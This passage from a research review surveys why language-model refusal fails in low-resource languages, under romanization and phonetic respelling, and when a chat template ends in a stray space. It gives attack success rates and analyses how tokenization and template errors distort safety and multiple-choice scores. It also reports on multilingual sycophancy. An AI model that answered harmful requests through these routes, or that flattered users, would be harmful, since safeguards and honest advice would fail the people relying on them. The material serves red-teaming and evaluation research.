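The scoring rule matters most for Guarani, where the rate would rise from 16% to 82%. In many of the unclear replies, GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request into English. In others it repeated phrases or misread the request, for example by mistaking a computer script for the script of a play.

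Even so, the gap between languages is real. Counted the same way, four mid-resource languages together reached 21.9%, and four high-resource languages reached 11.0%.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked native speakers to translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, which they grouped by their share of the web collection Common Crawl. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of requests in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. The rates for GPT-4 were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. In English, both models gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of requests.

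### Where things stand in 2026

Open models still refuse harmful requests much less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested several model families in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

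However, models can also refuse often in low-resource languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found high refusal rates in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu. The highest rate it lists is 61.6%, for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in Punjabi.

Developers' own results provide little information about low-resource languages. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall rate of 97.84% harmless responses to harmful requests. It reports minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. All seven have far more text on the web than Yoruba or Guarani, so the result does not show whether the gap has closed in the languages where it was widest. For an earlier model, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* describes a shortened set of single-request tests in English only.

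The low-resource results are also the hardest to score. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes model judges as unreliable there because replies may switch language, repeat themselves or contain corrupted script. It also lists the splitting of words into many tokens, which is severe in Amharic, as a possible confound in its analysis of model activations.

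### Eighteen languages in four tiers

*Minionese*, a benchmark published in July 2026, covers 18 languages and divides them into four tiers by the amount of training data available. Tier 1 contains English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and tier 4 contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese. The benchmark pairs each of its 385 harmful AdvBench requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length. The team tested versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

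With plain translations, the attack success rate against Llama averaged about 8% in tier 1 and over 70% in tiers 3 and 4. It was 97% or higher for Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. In tier 4, the rate averaged about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya.

The tiers predict the rates for some languages badly. Hindi is in tier 3, but Llama's rate for it was only 15%. Swahili is also in tier 3, and Aya's rate for it was 95%, far above Aya's average for tier 4.

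*Minionese* counts a reply as a success if the safety classifier WildGuard does not label it a refusal. A filter for incoherent replies runs first, but it checks only the language, valid characters and a minimum length of 20 characters. A fluent translation of the request would pass, as would advice on writing a play, though Yong and colleagues would have labelled both "unclear".

This scoring inflates the rate most in the languages a model understands least, so part of the measured gradient probably reflects misunderstanding, though the results do not show how much. Three of the five tier-4 languages appear in the table above, where 12% to 66% of GPT-4's replies were unclear. Much smaller models may well misunderstand more.

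### Harm recognised, refusal not triggered

*Minionese* also used probes to test whether the models' activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests. It measured the probes' accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In tiers 1 to 3, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to 0.5 in the late layers.

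The explanation that *Minionese* proposes treats refusal as a threshold. If h is the model's activation and r the refusal direction, the model refuses when

r · h > τ

Suppose the threshold τ is 2 (all numbers here are invented). A harmful request scores 3 in English and 1.5 in Turkish, and harmless requests score about 0.2 in both languages. A probe trained on Turkish can easily separate 1.5 from 0.2, but 1.5 is below the threshold, so the model does not refuse the Turkish request.

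*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* supports this account. It calculated a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages and added it to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, which restored refusal in low-resource languages. The model needed more of this direction there than in high-resource languages, which is consistent with it starting further below the threshold for refusal.

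The two studies' results differ for the lowest-resource languages. *Minionese* found that the harm signal nearly disappears in some of them, while the other study found AUC far above chance in all 23 of its languages. The results may differ because the studies tested different languages and models.

A probe trained separately for each language shows only that the activations contain information about harmfulness somewhere. *Minionese* therefore also measured the angle between the directions that carry this information in each language and those in English, where 0° means identical and 90° means unrelated. The angle was 40–65° in tier 1 and about 85–90° in tier 4. A refusal mechanism that developed mainly on English would receive little input from the tier 4 directions.

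This resembles what Wolf and colleagues found for retokenized English, where adding a refusal direction also restored refusal. Fragmented words could weaken the refusal signal, but so could too little training in the language. *Minionese* reports no token counts, so its results cannot separate these two causes.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Researchers do not agree on the role of tokenization. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, attributes weaker safety in other languages to "tokenization and representation bias". *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesizes that fertility may explain why safety training transfers poorly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. Its summary of the causes includes uneven pretraining, too little preference data in the languages themselves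 and poor transfer of safety, but not tokenization.

Each explanation makes predictions that researchers can test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Fragmented words | Refusal falls as fertility rises, even among languages with equal amounts of training text. Changing only the tokens changes refusal. |
| Little pretraining text | General ability and refusal decline together, and replies often miss the point. |
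| No safety data in the language | The model handles harmless requests well but answers harmful ones. Adding examples of refusal in the language helps. |
| Poor translation | Models refuse good human translations as often as the English originals. |

Deng and colleagues tested the last prediction. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate across the nine languages was 10.19% with human translations and 11.15% with machine translations. Bad translation therefore explains little of the gap in these languages, though it could matter more in languages such as Guarani, where machine translation may be worse.

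*Minionese* suggests that wording can matter too. It translated requests from English into another language, back into English, and into that language again. For Hindi, this raised the attack success rate against Llama from 15% to 48%. However, repeated translation can change a request's meaning, and the altered requests may have been less harmful.

There is good evidence that safety training data in a given language helps. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 50 examples in each of ten languages. In total, about 150 were unsafe requests with safe replies and 350 were ordinary examples. The average unsafe rate fell from 10.19% to 3.95% with no change to the tokenizer.

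This does not rule out tokenization as a cause, because a model can learn to handle difficult tokens. Consistency training also removed most of the failures that retokenization causes in English, without any change to the tokenizer.

Pairs of languages with similar amounts of pretraining text but different amounts of safety data would make a better test, and such pairs should exist. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compared languages on six kinds of gap in safety data and found that only two clearly follow a language's resource level. The others also depend on what local research communities chose to build. In Swahili, for example, an election prompted work on misinformation.

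### Separating fertility from lack of text

High fertility and lack of text are the hardest explanations to separate, because a language with little text usually also gets few merges. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility with accuracy on knowledge questions for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. The paper acknowledges that this pattern probably reflects both tokenization and the amount of training data. The 50 results are also not independent, because any other disadvantage of the high-fertility languages would affect every result.

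*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* used regression to separate the effect of fertility from that of a language's share of web text in Qwen3-32B. Web share still predicted how closely a language's assistant direction resembles the English one after controlling for fertility. After controlling for web share, fertility had a weaker association with this resemblance than before (p = 0.005) and no longer predicted the direction's strength (p = 0.544). This suggests that lack of text matters more than fertility. But the study did not measure refusal, and web share is only a rough measure of what Qwen saw in training.

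*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) varied the tokenizer itself, comparing 54 tokenizers on 31 languages and measuring, in bits per byte, how well the resulting models predicted text. The choice of tokenizer mattered most for the languages with the least training text. Replacing a tokenizer built from six high-resource languages with one built from all 31 improved prediction in 30 of those languages.

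So the two explanations may be connected. The less text a model has to learn from, the more it seems to depend on a suitable tokenizer, so tokenization may not account for a fixed share of the gap. The study notes that the languages in its sample that have little text also tend to have different scripts, and it did not test refusal.

In early tests of GPT-4, Yong and colleagues found that it refused 80.8% of harmful requests in Bengali, 45.2% in Scottish Gaelic and 17.1% in Zulu. This order fits the amount of text available in each language better than it fits fragmentation, since the paper classes Bengali as mid-resource and the other two as low-resource. If fragmentation were the main cause of low refusal rates, GPT-4 should have refused least in Bengali. Qwen's tokenizer, which extends GPT-4's, cuts Bengali almost into single characters, and GPT-4's own tokenizer probably cuts it at least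 as finely. Zulu and Scottish Gaelic use the Latin alphabet, so they can share longer pieces with English and other languages.

Deng and colleagues' Bengali results also suggest that tokenization is not the main cause. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer, so they received the same tokens, but GPT-3.5's unsafe rate was 28.3% and GPT-4's was 12.7%. Differences in the models or their training more than halved the rate, though tokenization may still have contributed to both rates.

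### Retokenizing text in 27 languages

Retokenization offers a more direct test. Ghosh and Jyothi applied it in July 2026 to six question-answering and reasoning tasks in 27 languages. Random retokenization lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of 23.7% relative to canonical tokenization, and lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by less than half as much. Character-level tokenization lowered scores further, by 41.0% for Llama, 16.1% for Qwen and 20.9% for Gemma. Scores fell more in languages with higher fertility.

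Retokenized text usually has more tokens, and the extra length alone might confuse a model. So Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one of the tests, a set of school science questions, with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Scores fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the 24 languages they list. The drop was 0.1 points in English, 4.4 in Hindi and 7.8 in Hungarian. The position of token boundaries therefore matters even when the length barely changes, and more in some languages than in others.

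These results show that a model's tolerance of unusual tokens in English does not carry over fully to other languages. They do not measure how much a language's normal tokens impair the model, because non-canonical sequences are unfamiliar to the model, whereas it saw the canonical ones throughout its training, even in languages that the tokenizer fragments.

Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main comparison: Bengali, Gujarati, Armenian, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. In these languages, Qwen's canonical tokens are already almost single characters. An average Gujarati sentence has only about 13 possible tokenizations under Qwen's vocabulary, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's, and many Armenian sentences have just one under Qwen's. Retokenization can hardly change such text, so a small effect does not show whether fragmentation harms the model.

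Ghosh and Jyothi's separate results for seven of these languages suggest that familiarity matters more than token size. The table shows accuracy on the science questions for three of the seven.

| Language | Qwen, canonical (nearly characters) | Gemma, canonical | Gemma, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Kannada | 47.4% | 56.7% | 39.6% |
| Nepali | 57.4% | 62.5% | 47.1% |

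Qwen, which was trained on these languages split almost into single characters, scored higher than Gemma did when Gemma's input was switched from its canonical tokens to characters. The same was true in the other four languages. Gemma is the larger model and scored higher than Qwen with its own canonical tokens, so a general lack of ability does not explain its poor results on characters. Its advantage with canonical tokens may come partly from a better tokenizer, but the models also differ in size and training data.

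Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen on English questions tokenized in many ways. With the best mixture, its average accuracy across languages on randomly tokenized questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But its accuracy on canonically tokenized questions rose from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the model became better at the task without becoming less sensitive to tokenization.

None of these tests used harmful requests. Running Wolf and colleagues' refusal test in Hindi or Swahili would show whether retokenization weakens refusal more in those languages than in English, but it would still measure the effect of unfamiliar tokens, not of high fertility.

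### The same language in another script

Changing the script of a request is a better test of tokenization than translating it. Hindi normally uses the Devanagari script, but many people write it in Latin letters online. The two versions have the same words, grammar and meaning, so if a model responds to them differently, neither translation quality nor its overall exposure to Hindi can explain the difference.

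*Minionese* reports that romanization raised the attack success rate for Hindi from 15% to 99% on Llama, and for Korean from 14% to 98% on Aya. Neither language is in the lowest resource tier, so resource level alone cannot explain the results.

The results for languages already in the Latin alphabet are less credible. Romanizing a Yoruba text should change little more than its accents, yet Qwen's success rate reportedly fell from 75% to 0%. *Minionese* also reports that the rate after romanization is 38 points below the English baseline, which would put the baseline at 38%. But it reports Russian as 48 points below the same baseline, which would make the Russian rate negative, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

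Even for Hindi and Korean, romanization changes more than the tokens:

- The model has probably seen much less of the language in Latin letters than in its usual script, and its safety training may have contained none.
- Romanization can remove information. *Minionese* writes Chinese without tone marks, so many different words look the same.
- A confused model may give an irrelevant reply, which the benchmark counts as a success.

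Romanization can raise or lower the token count. Older tokenizers often handled Latin letters better than other scripts, but *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) found that romanizing Ukrainian increases the token count with five of six recent tokenizers. With Llama 4's tokenizer, the increase was 9.5% to 19.0%, depending on the spelling system. The increase can be much larger with a tokenizer designed for the original script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that romanized text in eight Indian languages needs an average of 1.84 times as many tokens per word as text in the original script. For Tamil, the count rises from 2.3 tokens per word to 6.0.

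This variation can help test whether extra tokens or unfamiliar spelling weakens refusal. If extra tokens are the cause, romanization should weaken refusal most in models whose tokenizers split the romanized text much more finely than the original. The effect should depend less on the tokenizer if unfamiliar spelling is the cause. *Minionese* reports the attack results needed for this comparison but not the token counts.

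In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tried to link script, tokenization and safety directly, using twelve models and twelve South Asian languages. Their result seems to contradict *Minionese*. Romanization lowered what they call jailbreak success from 0.755 to 0.416, and mixing native and Latin scripts lowered it less, to 0.488.

The contradiction comes mostly from how the test defines a successful jailbreak. Its requests are harmless tasks based on Wikipedia passages, surrounded by instructions typical of attacks. The model has to state in a fixed format whether it complies, refuses or abstains. Any statement that it complies counts as a jailbreak, and a reply in the wrong format counts as abstaining. The lower score therefore means that models more often declined harmless romanized tasks or failed to use the format. It doesn't show that they became better at refusing harmful requests.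 Without the fixed format, the models complied with nearly everything.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report correlations of about 0.3 between these results and "tokenization", which they measure as bytes per character. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Devanagari letter takes three bytes and a basic Latin letter takes one, whichever tokenizer the model uses. The measure therefore reflects a text's script, not how a particular model splits the text. Even if it did capture tokenization, a correlation of 0.3 would account for only about 9% of the variation in the results.

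*IndicSafe* has a similar problem, because it measures tokenization with the tokenizers of two other models, IndicBERT and XLM-R, not those of the chatbots it tested. It finds an average of 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word in its twelve languages and no unknown characters, and concludes that script coverage does not cause the safety differences.

### Mixed languages and informal spelling

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied the informal mixture of Hindi and English that many people use in text messages. They wrote 460 harmful requests in English, then in this mixture using Latin letters, and finally in the same mixture with some words spelled as they sound, such as "dezain" for "design".

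They scored separately whether a reply was harmful and whether it addressed the original request. This avoids the main weakness of counting every non-refusal as a success. The last column of the table gives the share of non-refusals to the respelled requests that were on topic.

| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and respelled | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
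| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

Respelling the mixed text is the most informative step because the languages stay the same. It roughly doubled the success rate of harmful requests for GPT-4o mini and Llama, which nearly always understood the request. For Gemma and Mistral, the success rate fell slightly and many replies were off topic. Here too, a change in the input can weaken both refusal and understanding, by amounts that vary between models.

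Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenization is the root cause. They estimated how much each token contributes to a refusal by Llama. Harmful words contributed strongly in their normal spelling, but hardly at all when they were respelled and the tokenizer split them into fragments. This fits the idea that refusal depends on recognising certain words as whole tokens.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The analysis covers a small set of requests chosen because respelling had worked on them, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. In one example, the new version replaces an English word with its Hindi translation, so more than the spelling changes. Even where only the spelling changes, the model receives both unfamiliar tokens and an unfamiliar string, so the effect cannot be attributed to tokenization alone.

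They also trained Llama's upper layers to respond to the respelled requests as the model does to the English originals. On a separate, automatically generated set of requests, this lowered the success rate from 46% to 22%, and 91% of the replies that were not refusals stayed on topic. Like consistency training, this method improved refusal without changing the tokenizer.

Retokenization could separate the effect of fragmentation from that of unfamiliar spelling. Researchers could split the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the respelled one and compare how often the model refuses each version. If refusals fell equally for both, fragmentation alone could explain the result, but if they fell only for the respelled word, the cause would be the unfamiliar spelling. Aswal and Jaiswal did not run this comparison.

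## One space: chat templates and multiple-choice answers

A space at the end of a prompt is invisible on screen, unlike a respelling or romanization, but it can change the last token the model receives. In published tests, one such space made some models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. In other tests, the way the software tokenized a space changed which model ranked first.

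### How a space becomes its own token

Many tokenizers join a space to the word or letter after it. They turn "Answer: D" into Answer·:·␣D, where · separates tokens and ␣ stands for a space. If the text stops right after the space, the space becomes its own token, as in Answer·:·␣. The model must then continue from a lone space, although in its training text the space before a letter was nearly always part of the letter's token.

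*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls the general form of this the prompt boundary problem. The end of a prompt p always forces a token border, so the problem arises whenever p and its continuation c would have different tokens as a single text:

enc(p + c) ≠ enc(p) + enc(c)

If p is "Answer: " and c is "D", the left side is Answer·:·␣D. The right side is Answer·:·␣·D, which is a non-canonical tokenization of the same text.

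English prompts usually avoid the problem because, as *SuperBPE* (2025) explains, the continuation normally begins with a space, where the tokenizer splits the text anyway. A trailing space in the prompt removes this protection. Languages written without spaces, such as Chinese and Japanese, lack it altogether. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that the problem is common in such languages and makes the generated text significantly worse.

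Token healing is a partial remedy. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) illustrates it with GPT-2 and the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The most likely next token is "␣one", but if the prompt ends with a space, the model can no longer produce that token. Token healing deletes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the deleted text, here a space, so the model can produce "␣one" again.

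### A space at the end of the chat template

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report that they discovered the effect of a trailing space on refusal through a mistake in another experiment. They added one space to the end of the chat template, just before the model's reply, and sent 100 AdvBench requests to eight open models. The table shows the share of requests that each model did not refuse.

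| Model | Normal template | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The effect is clear for the first four models. Falcon answered most requests even without the space, and the changes for MPT and Llama 3 were only six and three requests. The rate also rose in larger models, from 1% to 72% for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and from 12% to 93% for the Guanaco of the same size.

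Lin and colleagues counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, a method that tends to overestimate harm. They checked 80 replies by hand and found six misjudged, including one that gave advice on protecting personal information instead of the criminal instructions requested. But errors at that rate could not produce a rise from 3% to 100%.

The space causes the failure only at the very end of the prompt. When Lin and colleagues put it before the template, or before or after the user's message, Vicuna's rate stayed at 3%. So the failure can come from a developer or evaluator who writes the template, but not from a user who types an extra space.

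The space also did little damage to other abilities. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3% under strict scoring, so a test of general ability might not reveal the mistake.

### Why the space weakens refusal

Lin and colleagues searched 10,000 web texts for lone spaces and found that the next token was most often a number. They suggest that a lone space therefore leads the model to begin a numbered list, a format common in helpful answers but not in refusals. The models' replies partly support this. No model began a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the added space.

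This explanation is incomplete, because many other characters also worked. Adding certain single letters, which have no connection with numbered lists, raised Vicuna's rate to 99–100%. A broader explanation is that any unexpected token at the end of the template disturbs the point where refusal normally begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the tokens opening the assistant's turn carry a strong signal of whether the content is harmful. With an extra token after them, the model predicts the first word of its reply from a different position.

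Llama 2's results fit this account. Under its normal template, the model begins every reply with a space, so adding the space only supplies a token it would have written itself. Vicuna and Guanaco use the same tokenizer but failed on every request, so the tokenizer alone does not determine the outcome.

To test the role of training, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space token before each training example for only one copy. The attack then succeeded on 23% of requests to the copy trained with the space and 99% of requests to the other. The copy trained with the space was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks, so training on one variation did not make the model robust to template errors in general.

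### How an evaluation script can make the mistake

An engineer who writes a template by hand can easily leave a space after its final colon. In a safety test, Vicuna would then answer every harmful request instead of 3% of them, and the printed prompt would look normal. *Chat Templates*, a guide to the evaluation software lm-evaluation-harness, gives "The answer is: ", with a space at the end, as an example of text that an evaluator can place at the start of the model's reply. In a test where the model continues freely from that text, the prompt would end in a lone space unless the software removed it.

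The mistake can also involve more than a space. Most of the models Lin and colleagues tested gave more harmful answers when used with a template meant for another model, as might happen when an engineer replaces the model but forgets to change the template. *LM Base Class*, from the same software's documentation, includes a warning that appears when a tokenizer has no template and the program substitutes a default. The warning calls this "very error-prone". The first version of Wolf and colleagues' retokenization experiment also contained template errors.

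The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and the two newest Llama versions among them were barely affected, so these rates should not be applied to current models. But a study of slightly newer models shows that refusal can still depend heavily on the template.

### Removing parts of the template

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They took three students that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them on harmless instructions, either with the models' usual chat template or as plain text without control tokens.

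The students distilled with the usual template became less safe when tested with that template. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for the Llama student rose from 12.2% to 39.8% after distillation with the template and to 29.8% after distillation with plain text. For the Qwen student, the rate rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template and stayed almost the same, at 17.8%, with plain text.

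Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the loss depends more on whether the student and teacher match in their use of the template than on the student's template alone, which they consider the main cause. The Llama student's rate rose sharply from the original 12.2% when both used the template and when neither did. It stayed close to the original when only the student used it (13.4%) or only the teacher did (11.4%).

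They then removed parts of the template during testing. Boundary markers show where the text or a turn begins or ends, and role markers identify the user and the assistant. The table gives HarmBench attack success rates for each student model before and after distillation with the chat template.

| Student | Full template | No boundary markers | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
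| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 39.8% | 25.8% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, after | 19.6% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 30.8% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that no single control token consistently explains the loss of safety, since removing the tokens did not eliminate it in every model. Without boundary markers, all three students were still less safe after distillation than before. Without role markers, the difference almost vanished for Llama and reversed for Qwen, but remained for Gemma. They removed the markers in groups, so the experiment does not measure each token's effect separately.

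The rows for models before distillation matter most for evaluation. Sending the request without any template nearly tripled Llama's rate. For Qwen, removing only the role markers did more damage than removing the whole template, so a partly correct template can be worse than none.

A template error can also change the conclusion of a comparison. With the full template, distillation raises Qwen's attack success rate by 13.1 percentage points. An evaluator whose script omitted the role markers would instead measure a drop of 3.0 points, and might conclude that distillation had made the model slightly safer.

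Running every test both with and without the template can reveal such dependence. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) does this for three safety benchmarks and reports the average loss of safety alongside the usual score.

### Two tokens for the same letter

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem with spaces. The prompt lists the options, usually A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The software then looks up the model's probability for each letter and takes the highest as the answer:

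answer = argmax P(t | S), over the tokens t for A, B, C and D

Here S is the prompt. But "D" and "␣D" are different tokens, so the software must decide which to look up. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a question about the form in which silicon most commonly occurs in nature, to which the correct answer is D, oxide. With the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, the two methods are:

| Method | Prompt ends in | Token for answer D | ID |
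|---|---|---|---|
| Letter alone | Answer·:·␣ | D | 35 |
| Space with letter | Answer·: | ␣D | 423 |

In both cases the prompt and answer together spell "Answer: D", so any difference in the model's choice must come from the tokens. This isolates the effect of tokenization better than the chat template comparison, where the extra space also changes the text. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also changed the text when they replaced the character that separates worked examples in a prompt. MMLU scores varied by as much as 23% in either direction, but part of that effect may come from the characters themselves.

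The argument for looking up the letter alone is that it matches the list of options, where each letter starts a line and so its token has no space. Looking up the space with the letter instead matches the canonical tokenization of "Answer: D", which the model is more likely to have seen in training.

Researchers have used both. The original MMLU test looks up the space with the letter. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), cited in *Mind the Gap*, looked up the letter alone when they compared models' opinions with those in public surveys. Hugging Face's Lighteval program handles the space differently for different datasets.

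### How much the choice matters

*Mind the Gap* compared the two methods on 15 open models. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, and the gain was statistically significant for all but two. Most gains were below two percentage points. Gains were sometimes much larger on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | Test | Letter alone | Space with letter |
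|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | MMLU | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | TruthfulQA | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | TruthfulQA | 67.3% | 68.2% |

On MMLU, whether Llama or Qwen comes first depends on the choice of token. On TruthfulQA, Qwen is four points behind Mistral with one method and almost seven ahead with the other. Qwen's gain of 11.7 points on TruthfulQA is the largest in the study. The paper's text reports this gain for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but the full results show a gain of only 1.3 points there.

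The token also affects calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Mind the Gap* sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|, over all bins m

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the model's average confidence in the bin's answers. If a model is 80% confident on average in a bin but only 70% of the answers are correct, that bin has an error of 10 points. Including the space in the letter's token reduced Gemma 3 4B's calibration error on MMLU from 7.4 to 1.7 points. Most other models improved too, but the error of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from 3.9 to 4.9 points.

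Numbered options serve as a check because Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps a space separate from a digit, so "Answer: 1" has the same tokens under both methods. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with numbers was 62.2% either way, whereas with letters it rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. Changing the order of the options had less effect than changing the token.

The effect shrank when the model reasoned before answering. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was then 69.6% with one method and 70.1% with the other, which is not a significant difference. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

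### Which method to use

*Mind the Gap* recommends treating the space and the letter as one token, and comparing models only on results obtained this way. This keeps the sequence canonical, so the test does not also measure how well the model handles an unusual token. That is a better reason to prefer the method than higher scores, which would be a weak reason on their own.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, recommends also adding a space before each letter in the list of options, which makes the token in the list match the token in the answer. *Mind the Gap* tested such a list with Llama 3.1 8B and found that including the space in the answer token still raised accuracy, from 61.9% to 63.3%. A mismatch with the list therefore cannot be the main reason for the difference between the two methods.

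The right token also depends on the tokenizer and the template. MosaicML's evaluation code checks whether a tokenizer encodes a space and a letter as one token before deciding whether to add the space. lm-evaluation-harness normally includes the space in the answer. With a chat template, it drops the space because the answer begins a new turn instead of following "Answer:" on the same line, so always looking up "␣D" would be wrong.

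### Which safety tests have the same problem

Any test that compares the probabilities of answer letters can have this problem. TruthfulQA has it when evaluators present its questions with lettered options, as *Mind the Gap* did. WMDP (hazardous knowledge), SafetyBench (safe behaviour) and BBQ (social bias) also consist of multiple-choice questions, but they can have the problem only if evaluators score them by the letters' probabilities. *Mind the Gap* did not test these three, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

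On WMDP, a low score suggests that a model knows little that could help someone cause harm, so a poor choice of token could make a model look safer than it is. An opinion survey has no correct answers, so readers would not be able to tell from the score alone that the choice of token had distorted it.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by letting the model write its answer and reading the letter from the text. This may be the only option for some hosted models, because lm-evaluation-harness cannot run tests based on answer probabilities through chat interfaces. But scores from written answers are not directly comparable with scores from letter probabilities. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) call it fragile to choose an answer by the probability of its first token, and Wang and colleagues (2024), cited in *Mind the Gap*, found that such choices do not match what instruction-tuned models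 write. Evaluators can also avoid letters by scoring the full text of each option, but they then have to decide how to adjust for options with different numbers of tokens.

Refusal tests such as AdvBench and HarmBench usually score written replies, so they do not depend on the token for an answer letter. They do depend on the chat template, and the failures that Lin and colleagues and Budathoki and colleagues measured were all in written replies. A better judge would correctly score such a reply as answering a harmful request, but the score would not show that a faulty template was the cause.

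*Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, another page of the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, advises evaluators to print the prompts they send and check the template. Printing the token IDs as well makes a stray space much easier to find. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Falcon's normal prompt ends with the IDs 44295 and 37, and the faulty one also has the ID 204.

Deleting all spaces and line breaks at the end of a prompt can remove line breaks that the model saw in training, because some templates, including Llama 3's, end in them. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the final tokens with the developer's own template. Only five of the eight models Lin and colleagues tested came with a template file on Hugging Face, so this comparison was not always possible.

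## Scores counted in tokens: a sycophancy test in 38 languages

A multiple-choice test scored by answer letter needs the probability of only one token. If the options are whole sentences, the software has to combine the probabilities of many tokens, often by averaging them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah and colleagues, June 2026) uses such an average to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The paper reports a higher rate in languages with little training data and attributes much of the increase to fertility. But fertility also affects how many tokens are averaged, so it is part of the measurement as well as the suspected cause.

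### A choice between two fixed replies

Shah and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They wrote prompts on 33 topics in which a user states an opinion or a plan and invites the model to agree. In one example, a user who has started an all-meat diet asks whether plants are mostly toxic to humans. Each prompt comes with two prewritten replies. In the diet example, the agreeing reply calls the diet an excellent choice, and the other cites the scientific consensus in favour of a balanced diet.

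Translation models turned the English material into 37 other languages, and two volunteers per language checked the results. With 150 items per topic, each model faced 4,950 choices in each language.

The model writes nothing during the test. For a prompt x and a reply y with N tokens t₁ to t_N, the software calculates the average log-probability per token:

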